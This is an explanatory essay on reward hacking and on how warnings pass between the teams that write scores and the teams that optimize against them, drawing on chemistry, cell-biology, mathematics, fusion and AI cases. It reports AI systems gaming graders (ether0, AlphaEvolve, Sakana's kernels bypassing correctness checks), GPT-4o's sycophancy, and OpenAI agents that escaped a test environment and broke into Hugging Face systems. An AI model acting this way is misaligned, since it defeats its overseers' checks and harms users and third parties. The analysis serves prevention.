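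Their reruns changed the generators' starting molecules as well as the predictors. Renz and colleagues had started the generators from a broad public collection, but the reruns started them from molecules like those in the training data. The engineers' choice of starting point may therefore explain some of the improvement. No laboratory made any of the molecules, so both sides measured agreement between predictors, not real activity.

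Langevin and colleagues concede that generators may still exploit biases. They also acknowledge that, even when the predictors agreed, one generator produced molecules that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds.

In *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023) saw no consensus between the two papers and tried to settle the question with a theorem that splits the overestimate into two parts. The first is the difference between the actual predictor and one of the same type trained on unlimited data. The second is the difference between that ideal predictor and the truth.

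Measuring both parts requires knowing the true values, so they used an existing predictor of activity against a protein as a stand-in. With 128 training molecules, the second part was about twice as large as the first. The search was still worth running, since its molecules scored about 6.8 on the stand-in predictor, compared with 5.8 for random choices.

This comes closest to a real division of the loss. The first part shrinks as the training data grows, and collecting data is usually the chemists' job. But the second, larger part is an average over the molecules the generator proposes, and it tends to grow as they become less like the training data. The chemists' share of the error therefore depends on which molecules the engineers search. Kajino and colleagues could reduce the error by keeping the generator close to known molecules, but their results were then worse.

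The field still uses some terms that place the fault in the optimizer and others that place it in the model. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, warns of "reward hacking" by generators, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, from 2026, lists "surrogate misalignment", meaning a score that doesn't accurately reflect the biological goal.

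### Greasy molecules and repacked metals

Some losses are easier to assign because the score left out something that everyone knew mattered. Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, ran a molecule generator against a docking score, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. The molecules that scored best were heavy and greasy. Greasy molecules make bad drugs because they tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly.

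Guo and Schwaller ran this experiment only once, to illustrate a weakness they treat as well known. Published results from four earlier generators also suggest this weakness. Their top molecules averaged between 0.22 and 0.45 on a drug-likeness scale from 0 to 1.

They then expanded the score to include drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and results from a program that plans chemical syntheses. Average drug-likeness rose to between 0.67 and 0.79, and the planner could find a route to most of the molecules. But the search became harder and found only four to seven distinct strong binders per run, compared with 24 to 49 when the score combined only docking and the synthesis planner.

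The team that wrote the docking program has a good defense, since it never offered the program's score as a complete description of a drug. Whoever decided to optimize that score alone made the avoidable mistake. In many projects that is the optimizing team, though it could be a manager who wanted a single number to report.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a case from October 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues trained a system to invent new crystals. A public benchmark counts a crystal as a success if it is reasonably stable, differs from the system's other crystals and matches no known structure. Before this training, 13.4% of the system's crystals passed. An early version of the reward raised the success rate to 37.6%, but more than half of the successes contained only one element, such as magnesium,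 with its atoms packed in a different arrangement. Without those, the rate was about 17%.

The gap in the benchmark's rules existed before anyone trained against them, and two other research groups' definitions of success had the same gap. It had done little harm, since single elements made up only 7 of the original system's 336 successes and 9 of the 915 from a competing system, whose training could influence the choice of elements only indirectly. Prakash and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to that choice, and their system learned to exploit the gap.

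Taking that freedom away would not have been a good remedy. When the researchers froze the part of the system that chooses elements, the exploit stayed rare, but the yield fell to 9.8%, lower than before training. Instead they penalized single elements and made several other repairs to the reward, each after the system had exploited an earlier version. The yield rose to 45.5%, with only four single elements among 1,138 successes. Nearly a quarter of those successes still rely on comparisons with few known materials, so some may be less stable than they appear.

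## Who could have noticed first in science projects

Prakash and colleagues looked at what their successful crystals were made of, discovered that their system was repacking metals, and could then change the reward themselves. In other projects, the people who first see a bad result may not recognize it, and it may not reach anyone who would until a deadline has passed. Porter and colleagues make foresight a condition of blame, so it matters which team had a fair chance to notice.

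Four science projects divided this work differently. In the best documented one, a research institute wrote the score and more than a thousand outside teams optimized against it.

### A contest to predict cells

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology research organization in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025. It wanted a computer model that could stand in for a common experiment, in which scientists turn down one gene in a cell and measure how the activity of the others changes. Arc's laboratory ran this experiment for 300 genes, using about 300,000 human stem cells. Turbine, a company that took part, reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that contestants received the results for 150 genes. Arc used another 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. First prize was $100,000.

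A prediction covers about 18,000 genes, and Arc graded it with three scores. The *differential expression score* measures how well a team identified the genes that changed. The *perturbation discrimination score* measures how well a team distinguished the effects of turning down different genes. For each gene that Arc turned down, the grader ranks all the true effects by how close they are to the predicted effect, then checks how high the right one ranks. A team scores 1 if the right one always ranks first and about 0.5 if the team guesses at random. *Mean absolute error* is the average gap between predicted and measured gene activity.

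Arc Institute chose the first two metrics for their biological relevance and the third, mean absolute error, partly as a safeguard. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that few models were likely to beat a simple average on mean absolute error, but that the metric could still reveal predictions far outside what experiments show. The domain team had therefore anticipated roughly the right danger, but it then disabled the safeguard.

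### How the cap disabled the safeguard

Arc compared every entry with a baseline, a crude prediction based on averages. lcmchris, in *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, lists the three baseline values, and the scores that contestants published fit a simple formula:

scaled score = (entry − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

Arc replaced any negative result with zero, averaged the three and multiplied by 100. One entry by a group of students shows the effect.

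| Score | Entry | Baseline | Perfect | Scaled | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential expression | 0.239 | 0.106 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Perturbation discrimination | 0.519 | 0.514 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.157 | 0.027 | 0 | −4.81 | 0 |

The students' error was almost six times the baseline's, but they lost no points for it because of the cap. They scored 5.3 points overall, compared with about −155 without the cap.

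The organizers justified the cap by telling contestants that a model could fall below the baseline on one score and "still outperform on other metrics". That reasoning works if only a few teams fall below the baseline, but almost every team did so on mean absolute error, and a team could then increase its error with no further penalty on that metric.

lcmchris also blames the scaling for making perturbation discrimination the dominant score. It did count for more than differential expression, since a gain of 0.01 was worth about 1.8 times as much. Xi Peng of Sichuan University, who came second, noticed the difference and designed an entry around it. By the same formula, though, bringing mean absolute error 0.01 below the baseline would have been worth 18 times as much as a gain of 0.01 in discrimination. The error score had plenty of weight, but the cap kept that weight from ever counting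 against anyone.

### Why larger predictions scored higher

Once the safeguard was gone, contestants could raise their discrimination score by exaggerating. An invented example with two genes instead of 18,000 shows why.

Suppose that turning down gene A really changes the two measured genes by (3, 3), and turning down gene B changes them by (0.5, −0.5). A team predicts (0.2, 0.2) for A. It has the direction right but the size much too small. Arc's grader measured distance by adding up the absolute differences:

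- from the prediction to A: 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6
- from the prediction to B: 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0

The prediction is nearer B, so the grader ranks the wrong gene first. Now the team multiplies everything by 50 and submits (10, 10):

- from the prediction to A: 7 + 7 = 14
- from the prediction to B: 9.5 + 10.5 = 20

A is now the closest match, so the prediction gets full credit, even though its mean error against A has grown from 2.8 to 7. Multiplying by 15 would have given exactly the right answer, but 15 and 50 get the same discrimination score because any factor above 7.5 puts A first.

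*Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens in general. A small prediction is close to any small effect, whatever its direction. When a prediction is very large, its distance from a true effect is roughly its total size minus a credit for each gene whose direction it got right, weighted by how much that gene really changed. In the example, the total size is 20 and the credit is 6 for A and zero for B, so the distances are 14 and 20. Exaggerating a prediction therefore makes the score depend on direction alone, rather than on both size and direction.

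Liu and colleagues also tried it on real data. They used the effects of 115 genes in another human cell line, K562, unchanged as predictions for Arc's stem cells. These predictions did little better than guessing by Arc's distance, but scored nearly 0.8 on a measure that compares only directions. When they multiplied the predictions by larger and larger factors, Arc's score rose sharply and then leveled off.

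Liu and colleagues deny that this amounts to hacking the score, and their argument is decent. The K562 measurements contained real information about which genes go up and down, but they earned almost no credit under Arc's score until someone exaggerated the changes. Still, the exaggerated version would badly mislead a biologist who wanted to know how much a gene changes. Exaggerating the changes is an exploit if Arc's purpose was to replace an experiment, and a reasonable correction if the purpose was only to tell genes apart. Arc had said it wanted to replace an experiment, but this score graded how well predictions told genes apart.

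Their team also had money at stake. It entered the contest under the name Outlier, used the training data to choose the factor that scored best, and won $25,000 for third place.

### What contestants disclosed, and when

Other contestants targeted the differential expression score. claudiachu99's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes what the students behind the 5.3-point entry found. For each gene to be predicted, Arc had told contestants how many cells it had measured and how many RNA molecules it typically counted per cell. Those two numbers helped predict how many genes would change, probably because turning down an important gene harms the cells. The students also noticed that the genes that changed were usually very active to begin with. They could therefore estimate how many genes to name and then name the most active ones.

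By mid-October, contestants on the contest's chat server were discussing a cruder trick. A team submitted its predicted cells on a logarithmic scale and its untreated comparison cells as raw counts, which made every gene appear to have changed. When a team named too many genes, the grader kept only those with the largest apparent changes. Because a logarithm shrinks large numbers the most, these were the most active genes, many of which really had changed.

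Arc updated its software to reject submissions that mixed the two scales. claudiachu99 then got around the update by setting the comparison cells close to zero and submitting the same average cell for every gene. This scored 10.19 points on the training data, compared with the 5.8 that the students' best earlier method had earned on the leaderboard. The method is worthless as a model of a cell because it gives the same answer whichever gene the laboratory turns down. Final submissions had already begun, and the students never tested it on Arc's held-back data.

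The result casts some doubt on Arc's claim, in its wrap-up, that teams still needed to capture real biology to succeed on differential expression. The students had reached 0.32 on that score without using the identity of the gene, compared with 0.22 when they used real measurements from another laboratory's experiment. The comparison is rough because the 0.32 comes from the training data and the 0.22 from the leaderboard. Still, claudiachu99 thought that the winners' methods did use biology, although they made no effort to get the size of the effects right.

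Contestants were in a good position to find these faults because they could run the grader on the training data as often as they liked. But they had a reason not to report them, since anyone who explained a trick publicly gave it to more than a thousand competitors. The commentary by Liu and colleagues appeared in November, around the time submissions closed, and the students published theirs after it was too late to enter. Neither group broke the rules, but an organizer who relies on contestants to report exploits should expect to hear about many of them at the end.

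Arc could have found the exaggeration exploit before the contest opened. It had the true effects, the grader and its own model, so it only needed to multiply some predictions by 50 and score them again, which requires no knowledge of biology. The trick with the comparison cells was harder to foresee, but a skeptical colleague might have asked in advance, as claudiachu99 did afterward, why participants could submit their own control cells.

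Several contestants were more forgiving. Turbine, whose team came 15th, called Arc's scores a reasonable first attempt and much less flawed than critics had suggested, but warned that models try a scoring function thousands of times a second, so they will find any loophole it has. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, nathanlapierre731428 was disappointed by the contest but didn't blame Arc, because such contests are extremely hard to run. Both views seem fair, but they are more about blame than about who could have noticed the problems.

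### A new prize and a new scoring system

Only Arc could repair the score, and it had already promised contestants how it would rank them. It fixed plain bugs as they came up, including a misplaced absolute-value operation that had made the discrimination score ignore direction. But Arc decided that changing the formula partway through would be unfair, so it left the cap in place and announced a second $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize. It took the 50 final entries that did best under the original rules, ranked them on seven scores, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. Ranking restored the influence of mean absolute error, since a very large error now meant a low rank.

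A team from Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won. Four of the team's members share their names with contributors to PerturBench, an earlier benchmark project that had developed related discrimination scores. If they are the same people, some of those who best understood this kind of score were contestants rather than organizers.

Adding scores also gave contestants more faults to find. Turbine plotted its results and found that one of the four additional scores unexpectedly favored teams that predicted an average cell instead of many individual ones. Turbine had done this itself, so the fault it disclosed may have helped its own entry.

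Arc rewrote the rules for the next contest. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) concludes that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". Final rankings would combine six scores. Contestants received no training data from the contest and had to predict effects in cell lines they had only seen untreated. Three lines were for the leaderboard and three others were for the final test.

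*Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, covers the results of the Arc virtual cell competition. The sequencing company Illumina won in November with a score of 0.4399, far ahead of FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, which scored 0.3348. The top five teams all started from the results of real experiments in other cells and adjusted them, much as Liu and colleagues had done the year before.

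Arc's analysis of the entries shows that models could score highly despite large errors. In the leaderboard cells, turning down one gene usually caused a significant change in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. The leading models also predicted that different cell lines would respond to the same gene much more similarly than they did. Contestants could shift their score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place, by changing only how they turned an average prediction into individual cells.

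None of this proves that anyone exploited the new scores. Predicting an unfamiliar cell is very hard, and a model can overestimate the number of changed genes even if the grader doesn't reward it. But a stronger optimizer would probably look for exploits in these places next year. Arc found and published these weaknesses itself within days of naming the winners, whereas in 2025 it learned a good deal from contestants' blogs.

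### Chemists who could change their own reward

FutureHouse both wrote the reward for its chemistry model ether0 and trained the model, so it could notice problems with the reward without waiting for a contest to end. White (2025), one of the project's two leaders, announced an essay on "all the ridiculous ways we had to avoid reward hacking". The paper by Narayanan and colleagues describes several of these repairs, roughly in the order they built on each other.

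Many of ether0's tasks asked it to write a molecule that met some condition, such as containing a given number of oxygen atoms or dissolving better than a starting molecule. A program can check those conditions easily, but it must also reject molecules that no chemist would take seriously. FutureHouse tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard measure of drug-likeness, but ether0 exploited them. To add oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other. To make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, in which two nitrogen atoms bond to each other. Peroxides tend to be unstable and hydrazines are often toxic, so both are poor choices for drugs.

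FutureHouse then switched to a precedent-based check, which Narayanan and colleagues call essential. It collected molecules that chemists had made and stored every ring in them and every atom's surroundings out to two bonds. The grader rejected any new molecule with a ring or local pattern not in this collection.

The precedent check had a predictable gap, because a molecule can consist entirely of familiar pieces and still be one a medicinal chemist would avoid. ether0 began to use far too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. The list of unwanted features that FutureHouse drew up at this stage also includes peroxides and hydrazines, presumably because they too occur in real molecules and so could pass the check.

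FutureHouse used this list to filter the training data and to award the late bonus. It filtered four kinds of task and wanted to filter a fifth, in which the model completes a partial molecule, but too few examples would have remained. The bonus applied only to the last 50 of the 434 steps in the final round, and a correct answer with a nitro group still earned its ordinary reward. The repair was mild, but a nitro group is sometimes the right choice.

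In another task, the model had to propose a one-step reaction that would produce a given molecule. The grader looked up each ingredient in suppliers' catalogs, so the model couldn't get credit for using ingredients nobody sells. It then used an older program, the Molecular Transformer, to predict what the ingredients would make, and compared that with the target. ishanjmukherjee, a blogger who read White's essay, found it remarkable that the model learned to propose sensible reactions from this signal.

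FutureHouse trained ether0 against a grader, the Molecular Transformer, that was worse than ether0 at a closely related task. The Molecular Transformer predicted the right product for only 64.1% of FutureHouse's held-out reactions, while ether0 reached 70% on the same problems. The grader may have done better on the reactions it had to judge, since FutureHouse had built those targets from well-established types of reaction. Even so, a chemist who knew the 64.1% figure would have had good reason to look at a sample of the reactions that earned reward.

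Any engineer could have noticed some of ether0's odd behavior without knowing chemistry. During training, it began to mix other languages into its English reasoning. FutureHouse used a language model to filter out the affected examples, and after the filter had removed the Arabic characters, ether0 started using Cyrillic ones.

FutureHouse also paid five chemists to review the model's reasoning. Each read 15 samples at $10 a sample, for a total of $750, which was far less than the cost of running 384 high-end processors for four days in the final round of training. FutureHouse asked the chemists whether the reasoning was genuine, faithful and exploratory, but not whether they would want to make the molecule. Asking that would have tested the reward as well as the model.

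FutureHouse also released the reward code along with the model (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025, *ether0*). Outside chemists can now look for gaps in the code that the laboratory missed, and unlike Arc's contestants, they have no prize to lose by reporting them.

### Mathematicians and their verifiers

Optimizers exploit graders in mathematics too, even though those graders can be exact in a way that graders in chemistry can't. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions whose output scores best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on 67 problems, many of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as an arrangement of points or an unusual function. The team consisted of two DeepMind researchers and two university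 mathematicians, one of them Terence Tao.

They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the *verifier*, the program that checks and scores each answer. Some verifiers tested a condition at only a limited number of points, though it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on a cheap language model, whose mistakes AlphaEvolve could exploit.

The first kind of loophole is easy to reproduce. Suppose a problem calls for a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it only at whole numbers. The function f(x) = −sin²(πx) passes because it equals zero at every whole number, but it is negative everywhere else and falls to −1 halfway between them.

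A mathematician can fix the verifier by making it allow for the worst case between the points it checks. The slope of this function is never steeper than π, and no point is more than half a unit from a whole number, so the function can't fall more than π/2 below the values that the verifier checks. A safe verifier would require a value of at least π/2 at every whole number, and this function would fail. Such a verifier also rejects some good functions, but the mathematician can avoid most of those rejections by checking more points. With 1,000 points per unit, the required margin shrinks to about 0.0016.

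Here the person who wrote the verifier can often recognize an exploit by plotting the answer. In mathematics, theorems also sometimes limit how good an answer can be. If AlphaEvolve beats a proved limit, either the theorem or the verifier is wrong, and it's nearly always the verifier. When an open problem has no known limit, as is usually the case in chemistry, an exploit can look just like a discovery, so somebody has to check the result by other means before accepting it.

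### Physicists who knew where their simulator failed

In their 2022 project, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center dealt with the weak spots in their tokamak simulator before an optimizer could exploit them. The project is an encouraging precedent because they built knowledge that usually stays with the domain team into the training.

Besides adding penalties and stopping conditions, Degrave and colleagues varied quantities they couldn't predict well, such as the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, within ranges based on earlier experiments. A controller that relied on one exact value would fail in some of the simulations, so training favored controllers that worked across the range. The chemists at the drug company could similarly train several predictors on different samples of their measurements and have the engineers search for molecules that score highly on every predictor.

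The physicists were in an unusually strong position to know all this. They had years of records from the machine that the simulator described, and could compare the two. They also had a strict held-out check that was quick to run, since an experiment on the tokamak lasts only a few seconds. If a controller had only learned to do well in the simulator, they would have found out almost immediately, whereas the drug company has to wait for a laboratory to make its compounds.

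The collaboration continued with *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), which reported up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and training times at least three times shorter. Faster training also lets a team do more optimization against the simulator for the same money.

In October 2025 DeepMind announced a more recent project, a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a tokamak called SPARC. The partners use TORAX, a plasma simulator that DeepMind developed. DeepMind therefore both develops the simulator and optimizes against it, which should make it easier to pass on knowledge of the simulator's faults. However, SPARC was still under construction at the time, so nobody had the kind of records that had helped the Swiss project most, those from the machine itself that show where the simulator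 goes wrong.

### Four projects side by side

| Project | Who wrote the score and who searched | Weakness | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Cell Challenge | Arc wrote it, outside teams searched | Credit for exaggerated effects and altered comparison cells | Contestants | Input checks and a second prize in 2025, new scoring in 2026 |
| ether0 | One laboratory did both | Credit for peroxides, hydrazines and too many nitro groups | The same laboratory | Precedent check, filtered examples, late bonus |
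| AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians and DeepMind researchers together | Conditions checked at too few points, unreliable language-model judges | The joint group | Stricter verifiers |
| Tokamak controller | DeepMind and physicists together | Regions where the simulator was poor | The joint group, in advance | Penalties, stopping conditions, varied plasma properties |

The table seems to support putting both jobs in one group. Where the people who found a flaw could change the score, they did so during the project, while Arc's full repair had to wait for the next contest. That difference follows almost from logic alone, since a team can't quickly repair a score it doesn't control.

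It is much weaker evidence that joint groups notice more. Arc's contest had more than a thousand teams competing for points and a public chat server for discussion, so its faults were likely to come out. A single laboratory can miss an exploit, publish a good score, and never appear in a table like this one. The four projects also differ in how hard they searched, how exact their scores could be, and how soon those scores could be checked against reality. The tokamak team might have done just as well if it had been two separate organizations with a thorough handover document.

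The profession best placed to notice first varied from case to case. An engineer could have found the exaggeration exploit, which Liu and colleagues explained with geometry, without knowing any biology. Recognizing an excess of nitro groups takes a chemist. For the trick with the most active genes, the students had to know both how biologists decide that a gene has changed and how Arc's software counted it. A project that shows its winning results only to engineers, or only to scientists, will probably miss some of these problems.

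The joint projects are also limited as evidence about blame because their papers use "we". The ether0 paper, for example, doesn't show whether a chemist or an engineer first complained about the nitro groups, how long the groups had been accumulating, or whether anyone had warned about them earlier. Arc's contest left better records. Dated messages from contestants and a public history of changes to the grading software show when Arc closed a loophole and, in some cases, who had been discussing it beforehand.

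## What incident reports show about warnings that pass between teams

Postmortems often record who first noticed a fault, because investigators review dated alerts, emails and decisions. That makes them useful in the dispute over whether failures persist because nobody sees them or because the people who see them can't act.

What a company should do next depends on whether anyone saw the fault. If nobody did, the company needs more checks, but if somebody saw it and couldn't get the work stopped, more checks will mostly produce more warnings for people to ignore.

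Postmortems are biased because investigators already know which warning mattered and can pick it out from others that may have been mostly false alarms. They seldom report how many warnings there were in total.

### A fault that readers found in two days

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 20, 2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that writes and improves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

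Readers tried the kernels and couldn't reproduce the gains. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Another, who posts as main_horse, found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana credited main_horse in a statement that Scrapbox's wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces under the date February 22.

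The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared the system to a student marking their own homework. The comparison also partly fits Sakana, which ran both the optimizer and the evaluation. But Sakana tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, and said the fault was in "the evaluation code", which doesn't show who wrote the faulty lines.

The incident at Sakana did not require a failure of communication between teams, because nobody there seems to have had a warning to pass on except the result itself. A hundredfold speedup should make an experienced engineer suspicious. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab that drew on outside feedback, lists observed exploits and offers a guideline for checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense.

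Outsiders could find the fault quickly because Lange and colleagues had released their best kernels with the paper. Sakana later built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The abstract mentions "exploitable loopholes" in existing benchmarks but not Sakana's own experience with one.

### Testers who thought something felt off

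OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the model could score higher by agreeing. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

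Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

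The warning reached the people who could stop the launch, and they overruled it. It was vague, though. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

The people who decided on the update also trusted the A/B tests too much. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so the model would tend to do well on the tests. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but the model hadn't been trained on it.

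OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company also promised to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch, but it didn't say who would give that approval, and its account of the original decision refers to the decision-makers only as "we."

### How sure somebody has to be

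A little arithmetic shows why a vague warning can be enough. Suppose that stopping the work costs C, that ignoring a correct warning costs L, and that the warning has a probability p of being correct. If stopping would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a failed order costs the drug company $100,000 and a week's delay for a closer look costs $5,000. The company should hold the order if there is more than a 5% chance that the list is bad. A chemist who looks at the 100 molecules and dislikes them, but can't say why, is probably right more than 5% of the time.

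The chemist's own threshold for raising a concern may be much higher. If colleagues will blame the chemist for a delay but blame nobody for a failed order, the chemist is safest keeping quiet until the evidence is overwhelming. A company can see this happening when it's only the people who raise concerns, and not those who want to continue, who have to prove their case.

### Navigators with doubts about a spacecraft

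On the Mars Climate Orbiter mission, one team wrote a model and another relied on it, though there was no optimizer. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor, wrote ground software that calculated the effect of small thruster firings. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, used the results to estimate the spacecraft's path.

The contractor's software reported the thrust in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every firing by that factor, and the small errors accumulated over nine months. On September 23, 1999, the orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometers lower than planned, and NASA lost it.

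NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) records the warnings unusually well. For the first four months of the flight, the contractor's files on thruster firings had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use them and relied on emails instead. The navigators began using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they could tell that the files understated the effect of the firings.

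The navigators had doubts for the next five months. One way of calculating the path consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference. The navigators discussed the problem by email and reported it only informally, although JPL had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The investigators concluded that the navigators hadn't communicated their concerns effectively and that the spacecraft team hadn't understood those concerns.

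An article in The Space Review accuses managers of refusing to respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". Both accounts could be true, since people who expect a demand for proof may well stick to informal emails. The managers' alleged standard would also have been nearly impossible to meet, because the thrust acted mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the navigators could directly measure only motion along that line.

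The team could see the estimates getting worse. The planned altitude at closest approach was 226 kilometers, and the true figure was about 57. In the last week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. The team believed the orbiter could survive at 80, so each estimate looked acceptable by itself, but the trend should have worried everyone.

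At that point the team discussed an emergency maneuver to raise the orbit but didn't attempt it. The team had a contingency plan, but nobody had finished the analysis, tests and procedures, or set criteria for using it. So the team could act in principle but had no practical way to do it. A project owner who may stop a search but doesn't know how to halt the running job would be in the same position.

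The quick diagnosis after the disaster is perhaps the best evidence that the two teams could have found the error much earlier. On September 27 the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the investigators had the cause. People look harder after a disaster, but the navigators had another way to check before it. The spacecraft had been calculating the effect of each firing itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth, though the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch.

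### Who was in charge of the orbiter

The case for blaming the domain team here depends partly on how NASA defined a root cause. A written interface specification required newton-seconds, and the contractor's software didn't follow it, so the investigators named the units error as the single root cause. NASA's draft rules defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that somebody could have controlled through a policy, or by following one. If the rules had used the last such omission instead, the root cause would have been the missing emergency maneuver, and the blame would have fallen on a different team.

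The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* (1999) reported that Lockheed would face financial penalties if a review board formally found it at fault. Yet in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, JPL's Tom Gavin, to whom all the project managers reported, said that nobody was blaming the contractor. He faulted the checks that should have caught the error. In NASA's training case study *Lost In Translation* (2009), Gavin adds that "it's unfair to rely on any one person."

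The investigators largely agreed with him. They found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test of the software. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had attended none of the main design reviews, and were running three missions at once. Engineers had dropped a daily rotation of the spacecraft without telling the navigators, so the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and each firing added to the error.

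Nobody clearly owned the whole mission. In its second report, NASA (2000), the board writes that it kept asking "Who's in charge?" and "Who is the mission manager?" People hesitated, and one replied that the flight operations manager was acting like a mission manager but didn't have the title. The board recommended spelling out everyone's responsibilities and appointing one visible leader over the entire operation.

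### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents went outside their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) the following month. The report's timeline of alerts and decisions is one of the most detailed public records of how warnings move through an AI company.

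Some of the trouble began with broken training tasks. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. On May 12 another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and on May 13 a third agent in the same experiment needed the same file. OpenAI says it didn't mean to create impossible tasks and tries to repair faulty ones, but finds it hard to guarantee at such a large scale that every task can be solved as intended. In some cases, training rewarded agents for getting around a missing tool, which can teach them to do it again.

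The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks whose creators suspected that some were impossible. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may still be solvable, but these numbers suggest that somebody should have examined them before giving agents a great deal of time to work on them. Checking for unsolvable tasks is fairly ordinary practice.

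People at OpenAI had several chances to step in:

- In late May, an internal team saw unauthorized activity by agents.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found more serious evidence. They took the affected service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7.
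- On July 19, another alert arrived. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later.

The first three of these dates came before the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between July 11 and 13. The team's observations from May were also highly relevant on July 5, but the leaders of the response that day didn't understand their significance. They fixed the immediate technical weakness and let the tests resume.

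OpenAI therefore had people who saw the problem and people who could stop the work. In June the on-call staff had both the evidence and some say over the run, and they judged that it could continue. That may have been a reasonable reading of a single alert, but it would have been much harder to defend if somebody had compared the alert with the May observations.

The outside investigation doesn't help much here. OpenAI asked METR and the safety group Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their work covers the agents' behavior in the worst week but not the decisions in May and June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those decisions.

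### The missing owner of the broken tasks

Where OpenAI discusses the training tasks and its response to the incident, it doesn't name the team that wrote or accepted the tasks with unreachable files, or say who decided to keep the 198 unsolved tasks in the evaluation. Even with that information, responsibility for ExploitGym would be hard to assign, because outsiders created the tasks and OpenAI ran its own version of the grader, which differed from the published one.

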